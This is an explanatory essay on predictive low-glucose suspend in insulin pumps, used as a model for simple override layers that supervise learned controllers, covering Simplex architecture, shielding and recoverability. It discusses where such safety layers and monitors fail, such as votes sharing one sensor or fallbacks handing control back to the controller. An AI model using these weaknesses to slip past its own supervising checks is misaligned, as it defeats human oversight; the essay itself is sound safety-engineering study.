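# Predictive low-glucose suspend in insulin pumps as a model for simple override layers around AI controllers

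## Insulin pumps, low glucose and the idea of an override layer

Predictive low-glucose suspend (PLGS) is a function in some insulin pumps that forecasts a person's glucose about half an hour ahead and stops insulin delivery when the forecast falls below a set limit. The rule is small and fixed, and it can only stop delivery and later let it restart. That appeals to engineers who need to limit a learned controller, one whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

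PLGS may be a sound model for a layer that forecasts trouble and halts an AI controller. The comparison is limited, though, because the original PLGS pumps overrode a schedule of insulin rates that the patient had entered beforehand, rather than a learned controller.

### Why the pump has to run all day

Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into cells. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the pancreatic cells that make insulin. Food and the liver keep adding glucose to the blood, but the body has lost its main way of lowering it, so without treatment glucose can only go up (Kovatchev, 2018, *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*). A person with the disease therefore needs insulin from outside the body when fasting or asleep as well as at meals.

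An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) divides this delivery into basal and bolus insulin. Basal insulin is the slow background delivery that holds glucose steady when nothing else disturbs it. A bolus is a single larger dose, taken to cover a meal or lower high glucose. The usual target for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Below 70 is hypoglycemia, and below 54 is serious hypoglycemia, which can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and, rarely, death. Glucose that stays high damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years. A severe shortage of insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, which develops much faster.

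Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, but even this takes time to act. In a study that Vettoretti and Facchinetti cite, the insulin level in the blood peaked an hour after a bolus. At any moment, then, the body holds some insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not finished acting, which clinicians call insulin on board. A pump cannot remove this insulin and can only stop delivering more, so glucose may keep falling for some time after delivery stops.

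The other half of the system is the continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that sits under the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2018) describes the sensor paired with Basal-IQ, a PLGS system from Tandem Diabetes Care. An enzyme on the sensor's probe turns glucose into a small electric current, and a transmitter sends a reading to the pump every five minutes. The probe sits in the fluid between cells, and glucose takes time to reach that fluid from the blood. In most of the studies that Kovatchev reviews, the sensor's reading trailed blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. Other estimates are as high as 18 minutes, with the longest delays when glucose is changing fast, which is when a current reading matters most for a safety rule.

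### Too much and too little insulin harm at different speeds

An insulin overdose can act quickly. In *Defective Awakening Response to Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, Schultes, Jauch-Chara and colleagues (2007) infused insulin into sleeping volunteers and lowered their glucose to about 40 mg/dL within an hour.

It is harder to say how long a low must last before it does serious damage. Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Duration of nocturnal hypoglycemia before seizures*, asked investigators around the world for records of people who had a seizure at night while wearing a CGM. They found four, all aged 12 to 17. In each case the sensor had shown 60 mg/dL or less for 2.25 to 4 hours before the seizure. Four cases gathered by informal request cannot establish a minimum, so they don't show that shorter lows are safe. Buckingham and colleagues also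 warn that a fast fall during the day can quickly impair thinking, which is dangerous for someone driving. An hour or two is a reasonable working estimate of how soon an overdose can do harm, though these seizures came somewhat later.

A shortage of insulin takes effect more slowly. In the trial reported in *Early detection of insulin deprivation in continuous subcutaneous insulin infusion-treated patients* (2006), eight people went without pump insulin for four hours after an overnight fast. Their average glucose rose from 150 to 225 mg/dL. Their ketones, the acids that the body makes when it lacks insulin and burns fat instead, rose from 0.1 to 0.9 mmol/L, a clear increase but below the 1.6 mmol/L that researchers class as moderately high.

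*Time to Moderate and Severe Hyperglycemia and Ketonemia Following an Insulin Pump Occlusion* (Klonoff, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight studies of this kind. After the first hour, glucose rose by about 37 mg/dL per hour. It took an average of 5.8 hours to reach 300 mg/dL, and ketones took about 14 hours to reach a severe level. Klonoff and colleagues also simulated 100 virtual adults. Glucose reached 300 mg/dL after 4.75 hours in those whose glucose rose fastest and after 9.25 hours in those whose glucose rose slowest.

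At the pooled rate, someone who starts a two-hour stop at 80 mg/dL would end it at around 150, within the target range. This difference in speed is the main reason to stop insulin when in doubt, assuming the person had enough insulin to begin with. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* lists illness, long fasting and a failing infusion set among the conditions that can weaken the link between glucose and ketones, so a normal glucose reading does not always mean that the body has enough insulin.

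### From alarms to closed-loop systems

Attempts to automate insulin delivery predate all the devices above. In 1964 Arnold Kadish used a simple on–off control to connect an intravenous glucose measurement to two syringe pumps. The Biostator, a commercial machine, followed in 1977, but it was the size of a refrigerator and was rarely used outside the laboratory. There was still no wearable sensor. According to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* (Anandhakrishnan and Hussain, 2024), the first commercial CGM came out in 1999, but it only stored readings for a clinician to download later. Real-time alerts arrived in 2004.

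A night-time glucose alarm helps only if it wakes somebody. Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005), in *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor*, filmed 20 children and teenagers through a night in a research clinic. They woke to 29% of individual alarms and to 66% of alarm events, which were clusters of alarms close together. The youngest, aged four to six, responded to 17% of alarms. But the child woke in all 11 events where a reference measurement confirmed glucose at or below 70 mg/dL. More notably, 55% of the events occurred when a reference measurement found glucose neither low nor high, and a family woken night after night by false alarms has good reason to start ignoring them.

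Alarms are also harder to hear in a bedroom at home than in a clinic. In one of the four seizure cases that Buckingham and colleagues collected, a 17-year-old had a seizure after her alarm had been sounding for two hours and 15 minutes. She was asleep under a comforter with the pump at her waist, and her parents, standing in the room, could not hear the alarm until they pulled the comforter back. People with diabetes also can't rely on low glucose itself to wake them. In the experiment by Schultes and colleagues, only one of the 16 volunteers with type 1 diabetes woke during induced low glucose, compared with 10 of the 16 without it.

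Threshold suspend stops the insulin once measured glucose has fallen to a set limit, even if the user is asleep and nobody responds. In 2009 diabetes researchers drew up a six-stage roadmap toward an artificial pancreas, which began with automatic protection against hypoglycemia. That same year Medtronic launched the first pump with threshold suspend, the Paradigm Veo, outside the United States. An American version followed in 2013. If the user did nothing, the Veo stopped basal insulin for two hours, then delivered it for the next four regardless of the sensor reading. Medtronic added the restart to guard against ketoacidosis.

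Threshold suspend can shorten a low but seldom prevent one, because by the time measured glucose reaches the limit, the insulin that will push it lower is already in the body (insulin on board). PLGS stops insulin earlier by acting on a forecast. Buckingham's research group tested such a rule in a clinic in 2009. Medtronic brought one to market outside the United States in January 2015 with the MiniMed 640G, and the FDA approved Basal-IQ on June 21, 2018.

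By then, closed-loop systems, which can raise insulin as well as lower it, were already on sale. The first commercial one, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, appeared in 2016, only seven years after the first pump that could suspend insulin automatically. Tandem's Control-IQ received FDA clearance in December 2019 and launched the following month, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*. These systems are "hybrid" because the user still has to announce meals. The manufacturers treated suspension as a step towards closed-loop control.

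### The override layer, and why PLGS looks like a template for one

An override layer is a separate, simpler component that can block or replace a controller's action. For a pump, the arithmetic fits on one line. Vettoretti and Facchinetti write the insulin that the person receives as the planned basal rate multiplied by a factor φ:

delivered rate = φ × planned rate, with φ between 0 and 1

In PLGS, φ is either 1, in ordinary running, or 0, during a suspension. It multiplies the planned rate in the same way whether a nurse or a neural network chose that rate, so the idea looks portable to other controllers.

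Six features of PLGS make up the template:

- It relies on one measured quantity, the CGM reading. Commercial suspend rules take no account of meals, exercise or insulin on board when they make their forecast.

- The forecast is short, about 30 minutes. A longer one would leave more time for insulin on board to wear off, but it would also produce more false suspensions, where the pump stops although no dangerous fall was coming.

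- The limit is fixed. Some pumps let the user choose it from a range, but it does not shift with experience, and anyone can read off in advance what the rule will do with a given forecast.

- The layer has power only to withhold. Since φ never exceeds 1, a fault in the rule can leave a person short of insulin but can never deliver more than the program had planned.

- A time cap limits each stop. Basal-IQ allows at most 120 minutes of suspension in any 150-minute window, so that a sensor stuck on a false low reading cannot shut off insulin for a whole night.

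- The backup action, which is what the system does once the layer has taken over, is to deliver no insulin, and designers think this safe for an hour or two.

The other five features rely on the last one. A crude forecast is tolerable if acting on it wrongly does little harm, and the figures from Klonoff and colleagues suggest that a short stop usually does little harm. However, the FDA lists inappropriate suspension among the potential serious harms of Basal-IQ. That tolerance for a short stop comes from human metabolism, not the design of the rule, so another machine could copy the other five features exactly and still have no harmless way to stop.

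A second difficulty is that the rule in Basal-IQ overrides a preset program, which is easier to supervise than a controller that reacts or learns. The FDA's description has the pump delivering "patient programmed basal rates", which the rule interrupts. The program runs the same way whether or not the rule stepped in an hour ago, and it never doses more to make up for missed insulin. A closed-loop controller does react to what happens after an interruption. Omnipod 5, as *Closed-loop therapy* describes it, forecasts glucose for the next 60 minutes every five minutes and doses accordingly, so it will deliver more insulin if glucose rises after a stop. Some controllers also learn. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* describes the algorithm in Diabeloop's DBLG1 as using machine learning and "self-learning algorithms" within a physiological framework.

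In 2012 Patek and colleagues proposed a "safety supervision module", an override layer on top of the controller in a modular closed-loop system. It forecasts glucose 17 minutes ahead, adjusts the forecast for insulin on board, and reduces basal insulin as the risk of a low increases, while a separate module beneath it may recommend more insulin or less. This is much closer than Basal-IQ to what a designer of AI safeguards would want to copy, but the evidence for it is much harder to interpret. Vettoretti and Facchinetti point out that, to their knowledge, the algorithms behind the module had never gone through a clinical trial on their own. Researchers had tested them in people only as part of complete closed-loop systems, where nobody could separate the layer's effect from the controller's.

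## How the suspend rule works, step by step

Basal-IQ is the easiest PLGS system to analyze. It makes one forecast, compares it with fixed limits, and repeats this every five minutes, when a new CGM reading arrives. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G and an algorithm from Stanford University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute do the same job with more parts, some of which matter less than one would expect.

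### Basal-IQ: a straight line and two limits

With each reading, the pump goes through these steps:

1. It fits a straight line to the latest readings. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Basal-IQ technology* describes a simple linear regression on three of the last four, so one missing reading need not prevent a forecast.
2. It extends the line 30 minutes into the future.
3. It stops basal insulin if the forecast is below 80 mg/dL or the latest reading is below 70.
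4. If insulin is already off, it restarts delivery when glucose rises, when the forecast and the reading are both back above their limits, when 10 minutes have passed without CGM data, or when insulin has been off for more than 120 minutes in any 150.

Suppose the last four readings are 130, 122, 114 and 106 mg/dL. Glucose is falling by 8 every five minutes, so the forecast for half an hour later is 106 − (6 × 8) = 58, and the pump stops delivering insulin. If the readings are 112, 110, 108 and 106, the forecast is 106 − (6 × 2) = 94, and basal insulin continues. Because the latest reading is 106 in both cases, a threshold suspend pump set to 70 would keep delivering insulin in both. If the faster fall continued, it would stop insulin 25 minutes later than Basal-IQ.

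Sensor readings are rarely this regular. If the forecast comes from an ordinary least-squares line through four readings, an error in the newest one shifts the 30-minute forecast by two and a half times as much. In the slower example, if the last reading were 8 mg/dL too low, at 98 instead of 106, the forecast would drop from 94 to 74 and the pump would stop. If every reading were 8 mg/dL too low, the forecast would drop by only 8.

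The limit for the forecast is higher than the limit for the reading because insulin on board keeps lowering glucose after the pump stops, so a rule that waited for a forecast of 70 would often act too late. The extra 10 mg/dL provides a safety margin and absorbs some forecast error. The limit of 70 on the reading rarely triggers a stop by itself, since someone holding steady at 69 has a forecast of 69, which is enough to trigger one. Cameron, Buckingham and colleagues simulated removing a similar limit from the Stanford algorithm and found little effect (*Sensitivity Analysis of a Predictive Pump Suspension System*, 2014). The limit is still an easy way to guard against a bad forecast.

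A single higher reading is enough to restart delivery. Cameron and colleagues justify a similar rule in their own algorithm on the grounds that once glucose has passed its lowest point, it tends to keep rising whatever the pump does, so a longer stop mostly adds to the high that follows. The pump restarts at the rate the program sets for that moment. Making Diabetes Easier's *Patient Training Module* (2021), a British distributor's course for Basal-IQ users, gives the example of someone who sets a temporary rate for 30 minutes and then has a 45-minute stop. The temporary rate runs out during the stop, so the pump restarts at the ordinary rate.

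Tandem checked the rule's accuracy by running it on old CGM records from 109 people whose blood glucose a laboratory had also measured every 15 minutes. The FDA reported that 84% of the 1,809 events were correct stops, 13% were false suspensions and 3% were missed stops. A stop counted as correct if blood glucose fell below 80 within half an hour, a level that is not yet hypoglycemia. Because the rule ran on old records, it never changed anyone's insulin, so the test measured how accurate its forecasts were but not whether stopping insulin helped.

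The rule was worse at restarting insulin. It missed 40% of restarts at the first opportunity, though only 12% had still not happened ten minutes later. The FDA accepted these errors because the pump repeats the decision every five minutes.

Each decision also involves very little insulin. In the trial that Tandem submitted for approval, participants using the pump without Basal-IQ received an average of 21.5 units of basal insulin a day, or about 0.9 units an hour. At that rate, a full two-hour stop would withhold about 1.8 units, and a ten-minute stop, the median length in the trial, about 0.15. Clinicians often estimate how far one unit lowers glucose by dividing 1,800 by the person's total daily dose, which gives about 39 mg/dL for these participants. By that estimate, a two-hour stop eventually leaves glucose about 70 mg/dL higher than it would have been, and a ten-minute stop about 6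 mg/dL higher. The two-hour estimate agrees well with the rise of 37 mg/dL per hour that Klonoff and colleagues found when insulin delivery failed.

The rule has much less control over boluses, which made up just over half of the insulin in the trial. Making Diabetes Easier explains that a standard bolus already under way continues to the end. A suspension does cancel the rest of an extended bolus, which the pump delivers over a longer period, and it blocks access to the bolus menu until delivery resumes. So if someone takes far too large a standard bolus for a meal, Basal-IQ can withhold background insulin but can't stop the bolus.

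### Losing the sensor restores the preset dose

If the pump loses contact with the sensor's transmitter while insulin is suspended, Basal-IQ resumes delivery at the programmed rate rather than keeping insulin off. Once contact returns, the rule can stop insulin again.

The rule also cannot suspend insulin when it lacks the data to make a forecast. The sensor described by Making Diabetes Easier takes two hours to start up, and Basal-IQ cannot suspend insulin during that time. After a calibration, the rule needs three new readings before it can act. When a sensor reaches the end of its ten days, the pump continues the preset program until the user inserts a new sensor.

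A pump that stopped whenever it lost the signal could leave a sleeping person without insulin until morning, with no measurement to show that anything was wrong. Going back to the program instead gives the person the same treatment as a pump without PLGS. But if the signal drops out during a low, the pump resumes delivering insulin to someone who needs less of it.

The Stanford system produced the same behavior with a method other designers could copy. Its algorithm ran on a bedside laptop, which stopped insulin by sending the pump a temporary basal rate with an expiry time. If the laptop lost contact with the pump, the temporary rate ran out and normal delivery resumed without another command. Cameron and colleagues add that a person is probably awake when the sensor signal is lost for a long time, and that the algorithm should not overrule their decisions.

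This part of the template is hard to transfer to a learned controller. Basal-IQ falls back on a program that the patient entered and would use without Basal-IQ. An override layer that copied this rule would return full control to the learned controller just when the layer could no longer check it. A designer would probably want a third option, such as a simple preset program that takes over from both.

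### Silent stops and noisy ones

Basal-IQ normally stops and restarts insulin silently. *Exceptional Usability of Tandem t:slim X2* (Pinsker, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that Basal-IQ's designers wanted it to work in the background. The user can turn on alerts for stops and restarts, but both are off by default. Otherwise the only signs are on the screen, where an icon and part of the glucose graph turn red.

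Suspending insulin without an alarm makes sense because the rule acts often and needs no help from the user. Participants in Tandem's trial had a median of five suspensions a day, and an alarm for each would have given them good reason to turn the function off. A manual stop does need an alarm, because only the user can end it. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *User Guide with Basal-IQ Technology*, the pump sounds an alarm if a manual stop lasts more than 15 minutes, then repeats it every three minutes at full volume until somebody responds.

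The FDA notes that users still receive the ordinary low-glucose alerts. The alert for a lost sensor signal is on by default, with a delay of 20 minutes. Basal insulin restarts sooner than that, so someone who loses the signal during a suspension may receive full basal insulin for several minutes before the pump alerts them.

Medtronic chose to give the user more information than Basal-IQ provides. Medtronic's *Basal delivery resumed* describes a message that appears after a threshold suspension and includes a prompt to check blood glucose and a notice if the suspension reached the two-hour maximum. Such a message could reveal a badly set program. With Basal-IQ, the rule could correct for an excessive night-time basal rate every night without the user noticing, unless they or their clinician opened the pump's 90-day history.

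### The MiniMed 640G: two conditions and a longer stop

On the MiniMed 640G the user chooses a low limit between 50 and 90 mg/dL, and the other numbers in the rule move with it. According to Vettoretti and Facchinetti, the pump stops basal insulin only when both of these are true:

- current glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the chosen limit;
- the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is less than 20 mg/dL above it.

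With the limit at 60, the pump stops only if the reading is below 130 and the forecast is below 80. If we use Basal-IQ's straight-line forecasts, the faster fall in the earlier example (a reading of 106 and a forecast of 58) meets both conditions. The slower fall does not, because its forecast is 94. With the limit at 80, the forecast only has to be below 100, so the pump would stop for the slower fall too.

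The condition on current glucose presumably keeps the pump from suspending insulin when glucose is high and falling fast, as after a correction bolus. Basal-IQ has a cruder version, which disables the rule when the reading is above 229 mg/dL. From that level, glucose would have to be falling by about 5 mg/dL a minute for the forecast to be below 80.

The 640G is slower to restart. Insulin must have been off for at least 30 minutes, current glucose must be at least 20 mg/dL above the limit, and the forecast must be at least 40 above it. With the limit at 60, a forecast below 80 can stop the pump, but only a forecast of 100 or more can restart it. This gap, called hysteresis, keeps the pump from switching on and off while the forecast hovers around a single number. Basal-IQ has no such gap, and half of its suspensions in the trial lasted ten minutes or less. On the 640G, though, a false suspension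 lasts at least half an hour unless the user steps in.

The two pumps also limit stops differently. The 640G keeps the Paradigm Veo's cycle of up to two hours off and then four hours on. If that cycle repeated all day, the pump would be off a third of the time, or eight hours. Basal-IQ's limit of 120 minutes in any 150 would allow it to be off 80% of the time, or about 19 hours a day, but the most that any participant in Tandem's trial accumulated in a day was 530 minutes, just under nine hours. On nine days out of ten, the total was 215 minutes or less. So Basal-IQ's cap breaks up a long stop but does little to limit the daily total. The Medtronic rule protects better against a sensor stuck on a false low, but it leaves someone who really is low without automatic protection for four hours.

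Suspensions can total more than two hours even when each one has a two-hour maximum. Medtronic warns that threshold suspend on a related pump, the MiniMed 630G, can under some conditions stop insulin again after the two hours, leaving the user with very little insulin and a higher risk of ketoacidosis.

### Five forecasts and a vote

The Stanford group tried several forecasting methods before it settled on one. In its first clinic study, in 2009, a forecast below 80 mg/dL stopped the pump for exactly 90 minutes, which prevented 56% of the lows the researchers tried to induce. Its next system ran five methods side by side: straight-line extrapolation, a Kalman filter, a second kind of adaptive filter, a statistical model, and a set of numerical and logical tests. The pump stopped when two or three of them forecast glucose below 80 mg/dL within 35 minutes.

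Requiring more votes to stop the pump reduces false alarms, but it can also make the system miss many more lows. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* (Tsichlaki, Koumakis and Tsiknakis, 2022) describes a study by Chase and colleagues that tested this scheme in 40 people. Sensitivity (the share of lows that the system caught) was 84% when two votes were needed and fell to 60% when three were needed.

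Voting can also correct only the errors that the methods don't share. All five used readings from the same sensor, so a falsely low reading could make all five wrong, and requiring a third vote would not have helped much. The same problem affects any override layer that combines votes from monitors sharing one data source.

The group also made the suspension more flexible by letting insulin restart after 30 minutes if glucose was above 80 mg/dL and rising by more than 0.5 mg/dL a minute. This lowered the average peak after a suspension from 158 to 149 mg/dL. Vettoretti and Facchinetti note that straight-line extrapolation was the only one of the five methods that played no significant part in triggering alarms. Basal-IQ uses only straight-line extrapolation, but a method that adds little to a vote can still work well enough by itself, especially if the pump can reverse a mistake five minutes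 later.

### The Kalman filter

By 2012 the group had replaced the vote with a single Kalman filter, partly to reduce the amount of computation. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It keeps a running estimate, called the state, and corrects it a little with each measurement. In a simple version for glucose, the state consists of two numbers, the current level and its rate of change per minute. With readings every five minutes, the calculation is:

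predicted level = old level + 5 × old rate

error = sensor reading − predicted level

new level = predicted level + K₁ × error

new rate = old rate + K₂ × error

forecast = new level + 30 × new rate

The first line carries the old estimate forward to the present. The next three lines, the update, compare that prediction with the reading and correct both parts of the state in proportion to the difference. The gains, K₁ and K₂, set the size of each correction. They depend on how noisy the sensor is compared with how abruptly glucose itself can change, so a noisier sensor needs smaller gains. If a reading is missing, the filter can skip the update and carry its prediction forward.

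This example applies the filter to the doubtful reading of 98 from the Basal-IQ example, using illustrative gains of 0.5 for the level and 0.025 for the rate. The filter's last estimate was 108, falling by 0.4 a minute, so it predicts 106. The reading is 8 lower, so the new level is 102, the new rate is −0.6, and the forecast is 102 − 18 = 84. The pump keeps running, whereas the straight-line forecast of 74 stopped it. If the next reading is 90, the fall was probably real, and the filter's forecast drops to about 70. The pump then stops, five minutes later than it would have with the straight line. The filter is less affected by one bad reading, but it responds slightly later to a real fall.

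At first the group forecast glucose 70 minutes ahead. In a home study, this reduced the share of nights with a low from 26% to 19%, but average morning glucose was 158 mg/dL, compared with 125 on nights without the algorithm. The group then shortened the forecast to 30 minutes and made suspensions harder to trigger and quicker to end. With the revised version, lows occurred on 16% of nights, compared with 30% without the algorithm, and morning glucose was 144 mg/dL, compared with 133.

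It is not clear how much of that improvement came from the shorter horizon. When Cameron and colleagues later simulated changing only the horizon, lengthening it from 30 to 70 minutes raised median morning glucose by only 8 mg/dL. But they warn that a longer forecast magnifies sensor noise. In a straight-line forecast at 70 minutes, an error in the newest reading shifts the result by almost five times the size of the error, compared with two and a half times at 30 minutes.

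### Which safety rules earned their place

The revised algorithm stops the pump when the 30-minute forecast is below 80 and restarts it when the forecast is above 100. The group also added several rules, most of them to prevent unnecessary stops. Cameron and colleagues tested these rules using records from 2,050 nights, including 1,125 with the algorithm switched on. They removed one rule at a time and calculated how the change in insulin would have altered glucose. The method relies on an average curve for how insulin acts, so small differences deserve little weight.

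The strongest argument is for the cap of 180 minutes of suspension a night, which protects against a sensor that reads too low. Sensor readings averaged only 71 mg/dL after the pump reached the cap, but true glucose was probably around 121, so the cap probably did not withdraw protection from people who needed it. Blood measurements the next morning showed that the sensor was reading about 50 mg/dL too low on those nights, compared with 19 across all nights. A long suspension was therefore a sign of a faulty sensor, which no limit on glucose could have caught because it would have relied on the same faulty readings.

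The evidence for the other cap, 120 minutes of suspension in any 150, is weaker, although Basal-IQ uses the same numbers. The Stanford group introduced it to prevent ketones from building up. Cameron and colleagues call it ad hoc and conclude that it may make no significant difference to ketones, because it applies when glucose is low, which usually means insulin is still active. In their simulation, removing the cap slightly reduced the risk from low glucose and slightly raised morning glucose.

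Under another rule, the system cannot suspend insulin while glucose is rising. Removing this rule would have raised average morning glucose from 151 to 156 mg/dL and cut a risk score for low glucose from 3.1 to 2.6. Cameron's group kept the rule because its system could not lower high glucose, but dropped it from a later design that could also give extra insulin. The right setting for the override therefore depended on how well the rest of the system could correct the override's mistakes.

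The algorithm also ignores any fall faster than 8 mg/dL a minute, or 40 mg/dL between readings. Glucose in the body does not fall that quickly, so such a drop suggests a sensor fault, often a compression low. The researchers had too few blood measurements to judge how well this rule worked.

Most of the benefit came from the filter, which halved the time spent below 70 mg/dL but raised morning glucose by about 12. In the simulation, though, a much simpler rule did about as well. It stopped insulin whenever glucose was below 100 and falling, subject to the same time caps. The risk score for lows was 2.9 with this rule and 3.1 with the full algorithm, and average morning glucose was 155 and 151 respectively. Stopping insulin below 80, whether or not glucose was falling, gave a worse risk score of 3.9 and about the same morning glucose. The improvement therefore came from acting early and only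 during a fall, which the pump could do without calculating a forecast.

But the simple rule stops insulin at different moments. In the faster of the two Basal-IQ examples, it would wait one more reading, until glucose reached 98. In the slower one, it would also stop insulin at 98, even though a straight-line forecast at that point would be a harmless 86. The simple rule also leaves little room for adjustment. A higher threshold would catch more lows, but Cameron and colleagues point out that people tend to wake up with glucose above whatever threshold the rule uses, and most would like to wake up at about 100.

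## What theory and simulation can guarantee

Stopping a pump can't prevent a low if the insulin already in the body is enough to cause one. In control engineering, the general condition is that an override layer must take over while its backup action can still keep the system safe. PLGS meets this condition when glucose falls slowly or there is little excess insulin. After a bolus that is much too large, however, a low can become unavoidable long before predicted glucose reaches the limit.

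### Simplex and the point of no return

A program can sort a list with a fast, complicated routine, check the result, and start again with a slow, simple routine if the order is wrong. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" sets out a related idea for controllers, called the Simplex architecture. Sha's doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

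Simplex has three parts: an untrusted main controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler trusted controller that serves as the backup, and a switching rule that decides which of them has control. Engineers need to verify only the backup and the switching rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this job gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes. This makes Simplex very attractive to anyone with a learned controller that nobody can fully verify.

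But a machine in the physical world can't start again after a mistake. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives such states as the reason a switching rule can't simply check whether the next state is safe.

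For the car, the correct test is short. If it can brake at a rate b, its state is recoverable as long as

distance to the wall ≥ speed² / (2 × b)

A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs about 6 meters to stop from 10 meters per second and about 56 meters to stop from 30. A rule that always braked 20 meters from an obstacle would brake needlessly early at the lower speed and too late to stop in time at the higher one. The rule needs to use both distance and speed, just as a rule for a pump needs to use both glucose and insulin on board.

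Shielding applies the same condition to systems that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build the shield before learning starts, from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the surroundings. They treat the problem as a game in which the surroundings can make any move the model allows and the system has to respond. Solving the game identifies every state from which the system can always avoid an unsafe one. The shield then either limits the learner to actions that keep the system within those states, or lets it choose freely and replaces only the choices that would take the system out of them.

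The model can be crude, but it has to include everything the real surroundings might do. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing shields typically assume known dynamics, which designers seldom have. They extend the guarantee to a whole set of possible dynamics, so that it holds even for the worst member of the set. For a pump, that would mean planning for the highest insulin sensitivity the user might have on a given day. The difficulty also remains for Simplex, where *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of the recoverable states as the main constraint on a safe switching rule.

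### Is "no insulin" a good enough backup?

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to test recoverability while the system is running. The computer simulates the backup from the current state and checks that the system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state where it can safely remain. For a car, that could be parked at the side of the road.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that their system stays safe whatever the untrusted controller does, provided its first plan is safe. The system always stores a plan that would keep it safe indefinitely. It accepts a new command only if another such plan begins with that command, and otherwise it carries out the stored one, so every later plan is also safe.

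An insulin pump can't stay suspended indefinitely, because a long stop can lead to ketoacidosis. Basal-IQ therefore has to return to the preset program, which may have caused the low. Mehmood and colleagues remark that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a switching rule can reject every new command. That wouldn't work for a pump, since rejecting all insulin is harmful too. A designer can therefore prove at most that a suspension is safe for a limited time.

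PLGS also leaves out the recoverability test. Basal-IQ extends the recent glucose trend, which was recorded while the pump was delivering insulin. A Simplex rule would calculate where glucose would go if the pump stopped, which requires knowing the insulin on board. Suppose two people both have a steady reading of 150 mg/dL, but one has just taken 3 units for a meal they then don't eat. Basal-IQ makes the same forecast for both, although only the person who took the 3 units is in danger of going low.

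*Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, compares insulin control to driving a car that has an accelerator but no brakes. The accelerator takes time to act and then sticks for a while.

### How much a suspension can do

Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the program delivers 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour, just enough to balance the glucose from the liver. The first half hour of suspension withholds 0.4 units. This leaves glucose at most 0.4 × 50 = 20 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been, and nearly all of that difference appears after the half hour is over. A surplus of 3 units would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. The pump would have to stay off for three and three-quarter hours to withhold that much insulin. Basal-IQ's two-hour stop withholds only 1.6 units,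 enough to offset 80 mg/dL of the drop.

The timing of insulin's action makes the problem worse. According to Kushner and colleagues, the action peaks at about 75 minutes and lasts three to five hours. The table below assumes that it rises steadily to that peak and then falls steadily to zero at four hours. It also assumes that the suspension starts at the same moment as the surplus bolus, which is earlier than any forecast could trigger it.

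| Time since the bolus | Fall from 3 surplus units (mg/dL) | Rise from a two-hour stop (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | less than 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 3 |
| 1.5 hours | 65 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 95 | 20 |
| 3 hours | 136 | 49 |
| 4 hours | 150 | 70 |
| 6 hours | 150 | 80 |

These figures are rough. The same curve gives a rise of 90 mg/dL for four hours without basal insulin, somewhat more than the 75 mg/dL researchers measured in the eight volunteers who went without it for that long. Cameron and colleagues used a similar calculation, but most of the changes they simulated were within 10 mg/dL. A fall of 150 mg/dL is far outside that range, and the calculation omits the body's defenses against low glucose.

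Still, it is good enough to separate the glucose falls that a suspension can prevent from those it can't. The next table applies Basal-IQ's limits to three falls, assuming perfect readings and no food.

| Cause of the fall | Glucose when the pump stops | Lowest glucose without a stop | Lowest glucose with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal rate 0.2 units an hour too high | 84 | below 70 within 90 minutes, still falling | 77 |
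| 1 surplus unit, taken at 110 mg/dL | 90 | 60 | 73 |
| 3 surplus units, taken at 150 mg/dL | 109 | far below 54 | far below 54 |

The slow overnight drift is the best case for PLGS. The surplus builds up gradually, and stopping the pump cuts off both the surplus and the basal insulin the person would otherwise need. With one surplus unit, the pump still prevents the low, but only by about 3 mg/dL, a margin that an ordinary sensor error could eliminate.

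With three surplus units of insulin, the pump stops 70 minutes after the bolus. Glucose falls below 70 mg/dL about 34 minutes later. By then it is 0.5 mg/dL higher than it would have been without the suspension, which delays the low by about 30 seconds. An earlier forecast wouldn't prevent the low either, because glucose would have fallen to about 62 mg/dL even if the pump had stopped at the moment of the bolus.

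*Design of a Modular Safety System for the Artificial Pancreas* reports a similar case in a clinic, where a participant had taken about 3 units too much insulin before she arrived for a closed-loop trial. The controller cut her insulin, and she took four carbohydrate supplements after alerts from a separate safety system. She still became hypoglycemic, but the researchers considered the episode manageable because of the alerts.

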